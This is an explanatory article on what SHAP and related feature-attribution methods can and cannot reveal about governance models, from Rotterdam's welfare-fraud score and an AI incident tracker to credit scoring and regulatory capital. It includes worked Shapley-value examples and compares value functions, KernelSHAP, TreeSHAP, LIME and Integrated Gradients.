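# What SHAP-style feature attribution does and does not explain about models used in AI governance

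## What is a governance model, and why is it hard to see into?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a statistical model's output by giving each input (or "feature", such as a person's age or a firm's last inspection result) a number for how much it contributed. SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, divides up the contributions using a rule from game theory. Public bodies and companies use feature attribution because many of the models they rely on are too complicated to read directly.

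A governance model is a model whose output informs the supervision of AI systems, institutions or people. Often, the model does not make the final decision. For example, it might rank welfare recipients by risk, and an official then decides whom to investigate. How much the official can know about the model depends on what kind of model it is and why it is hard to inspect.

### What goes in, what comes out, who acts

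Rotterdam provides an unusually well-documented example of a score that selects people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture to look for fraud among its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained and analysed the model file, source code and training data. The model used 315 inputs about each person, among them age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, appointment records and caseworkers' assessments, including remarks on physical appearance. It combined these into a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and referred those at the top for investigation, about 1,000 people in an average year. Some had their bank statements checked, and others had home visits from investigators who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

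The model was trained on data about people the city had previously investigated, each labeled "fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so a high score meant that a person resembled people in whose files the city had found something wrong, not that the person had probably cheated.

Similar scores rank companies. One, listed in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, is based on companies' compliance behaviour, environmental variables and the latest checks. The higher a company ranks, the sooner it is eligible for inspection.

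The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses a large language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms to which members of the public and specialists contribute. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a version of the tool that calls the language model twice for each incident. The first call summarises the reports, lists the harms, and assigns a cause and a risk domain, such as discrimination or malicious use. The second call receives only the structured list of harms and rates their severity in ten categories, from physical harm to privacy infringement. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool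 also assigns one of the risk levels in the EU's AI Act and stores a short written justification for every decision.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), policymakers and researchers use the tracker's output to follow trends, and the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have drawn on it. Nobody gets a home visit because of the tracker, but a mistake in it gives someone a wrong picture of what is going wrong with AI. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about one incident in five had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. In the June 2026 pilot, two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. After the team clarified its instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the team had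 worked out the clarifications on those same ten incidents, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do on new ones.

A monitor watches an AI system while it runs. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, argue that agentic systems (AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions) need this kind of oversight because officials have to supervise a process, not just a single output. Their example is Bürokratt, Estonia's government chatbot, which Estonia is upgrading so that a language model can query data held across the public sector. A hypothetical monitor for such a system would read the log of requests and actions as they happened, and at each step send an alarm or a risk score to a duty officer with the power to halt the agent.

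### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity

A model is opaque when people cannot tell how it gets from its inputs to its output. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the nature and scale of machine-learning models. Each source needs a different remedy, and it is easy to apply the wrong one.

Model owners usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a system they understood and that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that both arguments apply much less widely than owners claim. Disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if the model relies on loose proxies for what it is meant to measure, and people can easily change those proxies without becoming more deserving of the good outcome. People can't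 change their age, for example, so they can't game a model's use of it. Trade secrecy is meant to let innovators recover an investment, but when a public body builds its own model or pays a contractor to design one, the public has already covered the cost.

Secrecy is still the norm. Lighthouse Reports approached dozens of cities and needed nearly two years to assemble its material. Only Rotterdam granted full access to a model. The city refused to hand over the training data, but the journalists obtained it because the city had accidentally left it in the source code of a web page. External auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them, according to a report on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site.

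Disclosure helps only people who can understand what the owner has disclosed. Rotterdam released its model's ROC curve, a graph that plots the share of fraud cases a model catches against the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, for every possible cut-off. Few welfare recipients could have interpreted it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist consulted by Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing" after seeing the curve, though the city's internal documents described it as 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. Outside help can overcome this kind of opacity, so *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends wider technical education and independent experts who advise the people affected.

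Complexity can make a model hard to see into even when its owner has disclosed everything and the reader is an expert. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a competent person may understand every part of a model and still be unable to examine the whole, because there are too many parts. In Rotterdam's case, the parts can be counted.

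The city used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, or splits, about one person's inputs, and it ends in a "leaf" that holds a small number. Training begins with the same constant guess for everybody. The algorithm fits a small tree to the errors of that guess, adds the tree's output (usually scaled down) to the guess, fits a second tree to the errors that remain, and so on. Rotterdam's model did this 500 times. For a person with inputs $x$, the score is

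$$\text{score}(x)=\sigma\big(c+T_1(x)+T_2(x)+\dots+T_{500}(x)\big)$$

where $c$ is the starting constant, $T_m(x)$ is the number on the leaf that the person reaches in tree $m$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.

Each of the 500 trees in Rotterdam's model has up to nine splits and ten leaf values, so the whole model has up to 4,500 splits and 5,000 leaf values. A scorecard, which is a printed table that awards points for each answer and adds them up, might have fifteen lines. Amsterdam had a welfare model close to that size, with 15 inputs, according to Lighthouse Reports. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which in its basic form has one curve per input and adds up the heights of the curves at a person's values.

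The model is also hard to follow because the effect of each split depends on the other splits around it, whereas a line on a scorecard adds the same number of points for everyone it applies to. When Lighthouse Reports changed only people's gender in the data, being a woman raised the average score by 0.018 for people with children and by 0.022 for people without. This is a small example of an interaction, in which the combined effect of two or more inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. With 315 inputs, there are too many combinations for anyone to check.

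*Rotterdam risk scores*, an online interface made in collaboration with Lighthouse Reports, lets visitors run the real model and see a person's path through all 500 trees. For one hypothetical recipient, it gives the reasons for a score of 0.6661 in a single sentence with more than 150 conditions. One of them is that "spoken language" is greater than 0.5. The language field holds a numerical code, and many recipients have the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. The condition therefore appears to separate people with an unexplained code from everybody else, so a reader can follow the arithmetic without knowing what it is about.

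Cofone and Strandburg stress that a model's designers choose the type of algorithm, and therefore how much of this last kind of opacity there will be.

### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. Scorecards are interpretable, and so are models that add up a separate curve for each input, if there are few enough curves. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It is a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of the inputs, and auditors can look up the weights. Interpretability depends on a model's size as well as its type, though, and Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the boundary is blurred. A regression with thousands of variables is too large for a person to follow,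 and a benefits system made of thousands of hand-written rules can be.

When people can't understand a model by inspecting it, they fall back on post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method after training to account for the model's output. Feature attribution is one form of it. A local explanation covers one case, such as why this woman received 0.67, while a global explanation covers the whole model. Rotterdam had a simple global explanation, a list of inputs ranked by importance. Age came first and was nearly three times as influential as the next input. Such a list doesn't explain any one person's score, because an input can matter a great deal across 30,000 people and hardly at all for one of them.

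### What an overseer may ask

An auditor, a judge or a head of department who wants to "understand" a governance model may mean any of five things. The Rotterdam investigation gives an idea of what each one requires.

| Question | What an answer took in Rotterdam | What Lighthouse Reports learned |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs counted? | The city's list of inputs by importance | Age counted most, by a wide margin |
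| What would change the result? | Two copies of the data, identical except for one trait, and a working model to score both | The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often with poor Dutch as with good Dutch |
| What rule does the model follow? | The complete model file | No short statement of the rule; the journalists tested invented profiles instead |
| Is it right? | The outcomes of past investigations, ideally for a random sample | The city withheld the outcomes, leaving only its own evaluation |
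| Is it fair? | Flagging rates and error rates for each group | With all else equal, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men; error rates by group remained unknown |

An answer to one of these questions seldom answers another. For instance, knowing that age counted most does not tell an overseer whether the model was right about age. People under 27 made up about 7 percent of the city's welfare recipients but only 0.4 percent of the training data, or 52 people. The model relied most on age even though it had almost no data on young people, and an overseer would learn of that shortage from the training data, not from the model's trees.

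A readable rule can also be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a hand-written rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six consecutive months, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave. People can disagree about which comparison is right, too. In Rotterdam's data, women scored on average 0.01 higher than men, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 once the journalists held everything else fixed, because other traits associated with gender had lowered women's scores relative to men's. Which gap an overseer should worry about is a legal and moral question.

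A model can hardly be more correct than the standard people judge it by, and sometimes that standard is uncertain. In the tracker's pilot, the two experts' severity ratings had an agreement score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The interpretability gap, which these five questions measure, is what a person still cannot know about a model after reading its attributions. Most of the evidence on attribution concerns models that score people and firms from named columns in a table. Much less concerns models that rate AI systems. The tracker's language model reads running text, so there is no list of 315 named inputs among which to divide a severity rating. It does write justifications, but Rystrøm and colleagues caution that a language model's account of a decision need not reflect the actual basis for that decision. A finding about welfare scores may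 well hold for AI oversight too, but this has to be argued case by case.

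## How does SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs?

SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and divides that difference among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name and a general way of doing the calculation in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The rule for dividing is much older and comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how members of a group might share what they earn together.

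### Shapley's rule

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 in *A value for n-person games* (reprinted 2009). A game in this sense consists of a set $N$ of players and a function $v$, which gives the amount that each group of players (a "coalition") could earn by itself. All the players together earn $v(N)$, and they need to agree how to split it.

Shapley's method pays each player the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the players could join. It averages because what a player adds depends on who is already there. Suppose Ann and Ben each own a right-hand glove, Cleo owns a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for one euro while a single glove is worthless. If they join in the order Cleo, Ann, Ben, then Ann completes the pair and adds one euro. If Ann joins first, she adds nothing. Of the six possible orders, Ann completes the pair in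 one, Ben in one, and Cleo in four, so Ann and Ben each get a sixth of a euro and Cleo gets two thirds.

For $n$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the amount player $i$ adds by joining coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, because the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders and the players after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders.

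The resulting shares have four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, so nothing is left over.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

Shapley showed that three axioms determine the value uniquely. Later authors usually list the four properties above, which also determine it uniquely. This uniqueness is the main theoretical argument for SHAP.

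To apply the rule to a model, an analyst treats each input as a player and the model's output as the earnings. Shapley assumed that players could transfer their earnings to each other, which is no problem for a risk score, because a point is worth the same whichever input it comes from. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains what the properties mean for a model. Efficiency, for example, means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus a baseline that belongs to no input.

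The difficulty is in choosing $v$. When a glove owner stays at home, the others can still go to market, and what they earn is a fact. But most models can't run with an input missing. Someone has to decide what the model "predicts" when only some of the inputs are known, and the rule they choose is the value function. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over cases that share the known inputs:

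$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

The model's expected output is its average output when no inputs are known and its actual output for the case when all of them are known. SHAP divides the difference between these two values among the inputs.

### A worked inspection score

Suppose an inspectorate uses this invented formula to decide which AI systems to inspect first:

$$f=10+20A+10B+30AB$$

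$A$ is 1 if the operator uses the system on the public, and 0 otherwise. $B$ is 1 if the system has past incidents, and 0 otherwise. The last term adds 30 points only when both are 1, so it is an interaction. Suppose also that $A$ and $B$ are independent and each is 1 half the time, so the four kinds of system are equally common. Their scores are 10, 20, 30 and 70, which average 32.5.

Take a system with $A=B=1$, which scores 70. SHAP has to account for the 37.5 points above average. If only $A$ is known, the system might score 30 or 70 depending on $B$, so the expected score is 50. If only $B$ is known, it might score 20 or 70, so the expected score is 45. There are two orders in which the inputs can become known:

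| Order | $A$ adds | $B$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, then $B$ | 50 − 32.5 = 17.5 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| $B$, then $A$ | 70 − 45 = 25 | 45 − 32.5 = 12.5 |
| Average | 21.25 | 16.25 |

The contributions add up to 37.5, as efficiency requires.

The other properties give the same answer. Additivity lets us divide each term of the formula separately. The term $20A$ doesn't involve $B$, so by the dummy property $A$ gets all the credit for it, which is 20 points minus the term's average of 10. The term $10B$ gives $B$ 5 points in the same way. The term $30AB$ is worth 30 points here and 7.5 on average. $A$ and $B$ play identical roles in it, so by symmetry each gets half of the 22.5-point difference. $A$'s total is 10 + 11.25 = 21.25 points, and $B$'s is 5 + 11.25 = 16.25. More than half of $A$'s total comes from its combination with $B$, but the total alone doesn't show this.

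Here are the contributions for all four kinds of system:

| System | Score | $A$ contributes | $B$ contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use, past incidents | 70 | +21.25 | +16.25 |
| Public use, no incidents | 30 | +13.75 | −16.25 |
| No public use, past incidents | 20 | −21.25 | +8.75 |
| No public use, no incidents | 10 | −13.75 | −8.75 |

Public use contributes 21.25 points to one system's score and 13.75 to another's, because its effect depends on whether there have been incidents. A negative contribution means that knowing the input's value lowers the expected score, even though the formula has no negative terms. Analysts often rank inputs globally by averaging the absolute values of their contributions over many cases. In this example, the averages are 17.5 for $A$ and 12.5 for $B$.

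In a plain weighted sum, the order in which inputs are added doesn't matter. Lundberg and Lee note that if the inputs are independent, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value. An official could therefore work out SHAP values for a scorecard by hand.

Using only the order in which a decision tree checks its inputs, instead of averaging over all orders, can give unequal credit to inputs that matter equally. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a small example. A tree gives patients a risk score of 80 if they have both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. It checks for fever first. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the expected score rises from 20 to 40 after the fever check and from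 40 to 80 after the cough check, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40.

Now suppose the model adds 10 points for everyone with a cough. Cough becomes the more informative feature, so the tree splits on it first. The expected score for the same patient goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90, which gives cough 25 points and fever 40. Cough's credit has gone down even though the model relies on it more. Averaging over both orders avoids this. Fever and cough get 30 points each in the original model, while fever gets 30 and cough gets 35 in the new one.

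Lundberg and Lee call this property consistency. If a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every coalition, that input's attribution must not fall. They show that, once the value function is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attributions that are consistent, add up to the output, and assign zero to missing inputs. A little evidence also suggests that people find the division natural. In the 2018 paper, 34 people recruited online divided the 60 points in the original fever-and-cough tree as they thought best, and an equal split was the most common answer. But it is much easier to have intuitions about a tree with two questions than about a model with 315 inputs.

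### Filling in the unknown inputs

Lundberg and Lee's value function is hard to compute because it requires knowing how all the inputs vary together. They suggest treating the inputs as independent and filling in the unknown ones from a background sample, a set of cases that represents the population. The analyst keeps the known inputs fixed, copies the unknown ones from each background case, runs the model on each combination, and averages the outputs. This shortcut makes no difference in the inspection example, because $A$ and $B$ are independent, but it can change the result greatly when inputs are correlated.

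Suppose the model is $10A$, where $A$ is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, and $B$ always equals $A$ in the data. A case with $A=B=1$ scores 10, and the average score is 5. If we fill in unknown inputs independently of the known ones, learning $B$ leaves the expected score at 5, so $A$ gets 5 points and $B$ gets 0. If we fill them in only from cases that match the known inputs, learning $B=1$ raises the expected score to 10, because $A$ must also be 1. Whichever input comes first then adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 2.5 when we average over both orders.

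Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example of this form to show that matching can give credit to an input that the model ignores. This doesn't violate the dummy property, because the property applies to the value function $v$, and $v$ changes when $B$ becomes known even though $f$ does not depend on $B$. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, point out that every choice of value function gives different Shapley values, all of which satisfy the axioms. The axioms therefore don't determine which value function an analyst should choose. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, say that the variety of methods makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems right as an objection to the claim that there is one correct SHAP value for a case, though the result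 still narrows the options once an analyst has chosen a value function.

The choice matters most when $B$ is a protected trait, such as gender, and $A$ is a proxy for it, such as part-time work. (Real proxies are imperfect, but a perfect one makes the arithmetic simple.)

With independent filling, gender gets 0, which is correct in the sense that changing only the gender entry in a person's file would not change the score. But an official might take the 0 to mean that the model treats the two groups alike, when everyone in one group scores 10 points more than everyone in the other.

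With matching, gender gets 2.5 because knowing a person's gender helps predict their score. An official might wrongly conclude that the model uses gender. Sundararajan and Najmi warn of this mistake in fairness analyses, where a designer may have deliberately kept a trait out of the model. The 2.5 also differs from the gap between the groups, which is 10.

Matching also can't distinguish a model that uses the proxy from one that uses the trait itself. If the model were $10B$ instead of $10A$, matching would again give 2.5 to each input, because the two models agree on every case in the data. Independent filling would give 5 to $B$ and 0 to $A$. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a trait should therefore fill in inputs independently. SHAP isn't needed to find out whether groups end up with different scores, and the auditor should instead compare those scores directly, as Lighthouse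 Reports did with Rotterdam's data.

Janzing and colleagues defend independent filling on causal grounds. We learn something about $A$ when we observe that $B$ is 1, but typing a 1 into the column for $B$ doesn't change $A$. To find an input's effect on the model, they argue, we should set that input by hand and let the others vary as they normally do. We don't need to know what causes what in the outside world to do this, because we already know that the model's inputs cause its output. They conclude that Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was right and the definition it approximated was wrong, so researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating that definition more closely were making it worse.

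The argument against independent filling is that it makes the model score cases that don't exist, such as $A=1$ with $B=0$ in the example. In a welfare file, it might combine an age of 20 with thirty years of work history. Nobody has data on whether the model's output for such a person makes sense, but it still goes into the average. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports the argument that independent filling can give incorrect explanations when inputs are highly correlated. The disagreement continues, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls matching standard and leaves independent filling out of consideration.

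Matching is difficult in practice, though, because analysts usually don't know how the inputs vary together and have to estimate it. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) compares the many ways of doing this. The most obvious is to average over the training cases that share the known values, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when values are finely measured. If no one else in the data has exactly your blood pressure, knowing your blood pressure identifies you and therefore your score. The same is true of your weight and every other precise measurement. Whichever input comes first gets all the credit, so after averaging over the orders, all inputs get equal credit regardless of what the model does.

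One test used records of 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that used only three of the ten available inputs. Matching also gave credit to the seven unused inputs. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but the results then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match.

*Causal Shapley Values* proposes a third approach that accounts for how the inputs affect each other in the real world. If being a woman makes part-time work more likely, then part of the effect of gender on the score runs through part-time work. In the extreme example where $B$ fully determines $A$, setting $B$ to 1 also sets $A$ to 1, and each input gets 2.5. If $A$ determined $B$ instead, setting $B$ would not change $A$, and $B$ would get 0. The method can also separate direct from indirect effects, so it could show that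 all 2.5 points for gender are indirect. That is closer to what someone worried about discrimination wants to know, but the analyst must know which inputs affect which.

### Compared with whom?

SHAP values depend on the background sample, even with independent filling. The table below gives the contributions for the same system as before, with $A=B=1$ and a score of 70, under four backgrounds. In the first three, half of the background systems have past incidents, independently of public use.

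| Background | Average score | $A$ contributes | $B$ contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of systems in public use | 32.5 | 21.25 | 16.25 |
| 80 percent in public use | 43 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| All in public use | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| One reference system, with no public use and no incidents | 10 | 35 | 25 |

The model and the case are the same in every row. In the first row, public use is the main reason for the high score, while in the second the main reason is past incidents. In the third, public use contributes nothing because every system in the comparison is in public use.

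Sundararajan and Najmi regard one consequence of this as a defect because it breaches symmetry. If a model simply adds two inputs, and both have the value 2 in some case, they may still get different credit because one is usually lower than the other. Janzing and colleagues reply that we should expect this, because the input further from its average does more to explain why the output is far from its own average. The word "contribution" may be ill-defined, but the reply is persuasive as long as the reader knows what the average is an average of.

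SHAP charts often don't name their background sample, so readers can't tell what the prediction is being compared with. Analysts commonly take the sample from the training data. For a model like Rotterdam's, the attributions would then explain why a person's score differs from those of people the city had already investigated, not from those of welfare recipients in general.

### Making the calculation feasible

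The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ coalitions, so each extra input doubles the number. Amsterdam's welfare model, with 15 inputs, has 32,768 coalitions. With a background sample of 100 cases, explaining one person's score by brute force would take about 3.3 million runs of the model, which is feasible. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, and $2^{315}$ is a number with 95 digits. Exact computation is NP-hard for models in general, which means no one knows a method whose running time stays manageable as inputs are added. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, note that software therefore usually approximates Shapley values.

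KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, approximates them for any kind of model. It needs only to run the model, not to look inside it. It works as follows:

1. Pick a sample of coalitions.
2. For each one, keep the inputs in the coalition at their actual values, fill in the rest from the background sample, and average the model's outputs.
3. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts these averages from which inputs were in the coalition, while forcing it to give the average output for the empty coalition and the actual output for the full one.
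4. Read off the regression coefficients, which are the estimated SHAP values.

The weight of a coalition with $s$ of the $n$ inputs is

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The weights are largest for coalitions with very few inputs or nearly all of them, where the effect of a single input is easiest to see. With 15 inputs, a coalition of one gets 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression gives exactly the Shapley values when it uses these weights and includes all coalitions.

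We can check this on the inspection score. Knowing $A$ alone raises the expected score by 17.5 points, and knowing $B$ alone raises it by 12.5. Those add up to 30, but the coefficients have to add up to 37.5. The two coalitions have equal weight, so the best fit splits the missing 7.5 points equally, which again gives 21.25 for $A$ and 16.25 for $B$.

KernelSHAP uses only some of the coalitions, so its results contain sampling noise, and two runs on the same case can differ. Reducing the noise takes time. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) studied a kidney-disease model with 333 inputs, about as many as Rotterdam's. They estimated that methods of this kind would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce stable values for the paper's explanations. The time needed is no obstacle to explaining one decision, but it is a nuisance when explaining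 a whole caseload.

TreeSHAP, introduced in a 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, is much faster but works only for models made of decision trees. It relies on the fact that each leaf depends only on the inputs along the path to it. In Rotterdam's model, no leaf can depend on more than nine of the 315 inputs. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of the coalitions of each size would end up in each branch, instead of evaluating the coalitions one by one. It has to track the sizes separately because the Shapley formula weights coalitions by size. At each leaf, it converts the proportions into contributions for the inputs on the path. Because of additivity, it can handle each tree separately and add up the results.

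For a model with $T$ trees, at most $L$ leaves per tree, a maximum depth of $D$ and $M$ inputs, TreeSHAP reduces the running time from order $TL2^M$ to order $TLD^2$. For Rotterdam's model, $TLD^2$ is at most 500 × 10 × 81, or 405,000. In the 2018 paper, TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction by a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs. TreeSHAP does no random sampling, so the same settings always give the same answer.

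An exact answer still depends on the value function. When the original TreeSHAP reaches a split on an unknown input, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way, which differs from both independent filling and true matching. Sundararajan and Najmi found the underlying assumption unclear and asked Lundberg, who replied that the inputs follow "the distribution generated by the tree". In the $10A$ example, $B$ would receive zero attribution if the tree split only on $A$. The 2019 paper also describes a version of TreeSHAP that uses a background sample and treats the inputs as independent. Janzing and colleagues report that the SHAP software has since moved towards the approach they recommend. Two offices could therefore run SHAP on the same trees and get different numbers because they used different versions or settings.

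For Rotterdam's model, TreeSHAP in its basic form would explain the sum of the trees' outputs, not the final score between 0 and 1. A contribution of +0.5 to the sum would raise a score of 0.50 to about 0.62 and a score of 0.90 to about 0.94, so an official who read it as half a point on the final score would greatly overestimate its effect. Lundberg and colleagues say there's no simple way to convert the values exactly from one scale to the other, which is one reason they developed the version with a background sample.

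### LIME and Integrated Gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case. It creates many altered versions of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the complicated model on each version, gives more weight to versions closer to the original, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the explanation. KernelSHAP has the same structure but different weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin chose LIME's weights and its penalty for complexity by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee show that the results therefore need not be consistent or add up to the model's output. For the inspection score, suppose LIME switches $A$ and $B$ on and off and there is no penalty. If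 all four combinations count equally, the coefficients are 35 for $A$ and 25 for $B$, and the linear model predicts 62.5 for a system that scores 70. If nearby versions count far more than distant ones, the coefficients approach 50 and 40. The user's definition of "nearby" can therefore change the explanation considerably.

Integrated Gradients is a method for models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, such as neural networks. Sundararajan and Najmi describe it as a relative of the Shapley value for continuous inputs. The analyst chooses a baseline case $x'$ and moves in a straight line from it to the actual case $x$. At each point along the way, the method measures how fast the output changes with each input, and it adds up these rates of change:

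$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If $A$ and $B$ in the inspection score rise together continuously from 0 to 1, with $A=B=\alpha$ at each point, the score's rate of change is $20+30\alpha$ for $A$ and $10+30\alpha$ for $B$. Over the whole path, these add up to 35 and 25. They match the Shapley values for a single reference system with $A=B=0$, but the two methods don't always agree. If the interaction were $30A^2B$ instead of $30AB$, Shapley's rule would still divide its 30 points equally, while Integrated Gradients would give 20 to $A$ and 10 to $B$. Integrated Gradients can't explain gradient-boosted trees, because their output moves in jumps and has no useful rate of change. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which an agency that rents a language model over the internet usually doesn't have.

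## What are the attributions used for in governance?

Analysts use SHAP values to explain individual decisions, defend a risk model to a supervisor, monitor deployed models, and look for the causes of outcomes across people or countries. The standard an attribution must meet depends on the use, and looking for causes requires measuring causal effects, which SHAP doesn't do.

### Reasons for a single decision

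A lender that refuses a loan may be legally required to tell the applicant why. If the score comes from boosted trees, SHAP provides candidate reasons by listing the inputs that lowered the score and how much each one lowered it.

In *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*, Rida (2019) set out to show that a bank could use gradient-boosted trees under existing rules. Rida trained XGBoost, a common version of these models, to score car loan applicants at an unnamed lender, "BANK A". Rida compared it with the bank's own model, partly on data from outside the training period, and reported that it was much better at catching defaults. Rida then used XGBoost's built-in Shapley value calculation to draw force plots for one applicant with a high score and one with a low score. A force plot shows how much each input raises or lowers the score from the baseline. Rida wanted to persuade the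 bank's model validators, and ultimately US and European regulators, that boosted trees were less of a black box than they thought.

An applicant needs something more specific. Suppose a lender uses this invented score and approves anyone with at least 550 points:

$$\text{score}=700-2U-80L$$

$U$ is the percentage of available credit that a person is using, and $L$ is the number of late payments they made in the past year. An applicant with $U=70$ and $L=1$ scores 480, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant has $U=50$ and $L=0.8$, while the average approved applicant has $U=40$ and $L=0.1$.

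| Compared with | Average score | Credit use contributes | Late payments contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 536 | −40 | −16 |
| Approved applicants | 612 | −60 | −72 |

As in the inspection example, the comparison group determines which reason comes first. The second row seems more useful to her, because she presumably wants to know how she differs from people who got the loan. A lender that draws its background sample from all applicants without considering the choice will give her the first row's answer instead.

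She can't tell from either row what would have changed the decision. She was 70 points short, and without the late payment she would have had 80 more points and got the loan. Halving her credit use would have added exactly the 70 she needed. She could work this out from the formula, but not if the score came from hundreds of decision trees.

The units of a SHAP contribution can also be misleading. Most borrowers repay, so lenders often give defaults extra weight in training. Rida points out that the model's output is then no longer a real probability of default. Unless the lender recalibrates the model afterwards, a contribution of 0.10 doesn't mean ten percentage points of extra risk.

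### Defending a capital figure to a supervisor

A bank supervisor is less interested in one customer's score than in whether the bank holds enough capital, and wants to know where the bank's capital figure comes from. *SHARC* ("SHAP for Regulatory Capital"; Vadrevu, 2026) proposes using SHAP to show this. It is intended for two supervisory exercises: ICAAP, in which a bank assesses its own capital needs, and CCAR, the US Federal Reserve's capital review.

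Stressed value-at-risk (SVaR) is roughly the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred while markets are under stress. Vadrevu's model estimates it in two stages. First, a Gaussian process regression for each of seven stock indices predicts the index's average return and volatility. Then a separate calculation turns the 14 predictions into a single SVaR. Gaussian process regression predicts by comparing a new situation with past ones, and it has no short formula that a supervisor could check.

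Vadrevu made up three scenarios, each 252 trading days long: a war in West Asia, a climate shock, and a bursting AI bubble combined with heavier regulation. For the last day of each, Vadrevu applied KernelSHAP to the 14 predictions. The SVaR was −2.22, −2.10 and −2.16 percent, respectively. In the AI scenario, the S&P 500 fell by 45 percent, and its predicted return was the largest contributor to the loss. Vadrevu reports that predicted returns mattered more than predicted volatility in all three scenarios.

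The obvious weakness is that SHAP explains only the stage after the opaque one, which is a calculation the bank wrote itself. A supervisor learns that a low predicted return for European shares increased the capital figure, but not why the Gaussian process predicted that return. Treating the seven index shocks as the inputs and rerunning both stages for every combination of them would be more informative. There are only $2^7=128$ combinations, so the Shapley values would be exact, though the bank would have to refit its regressions for each combination.

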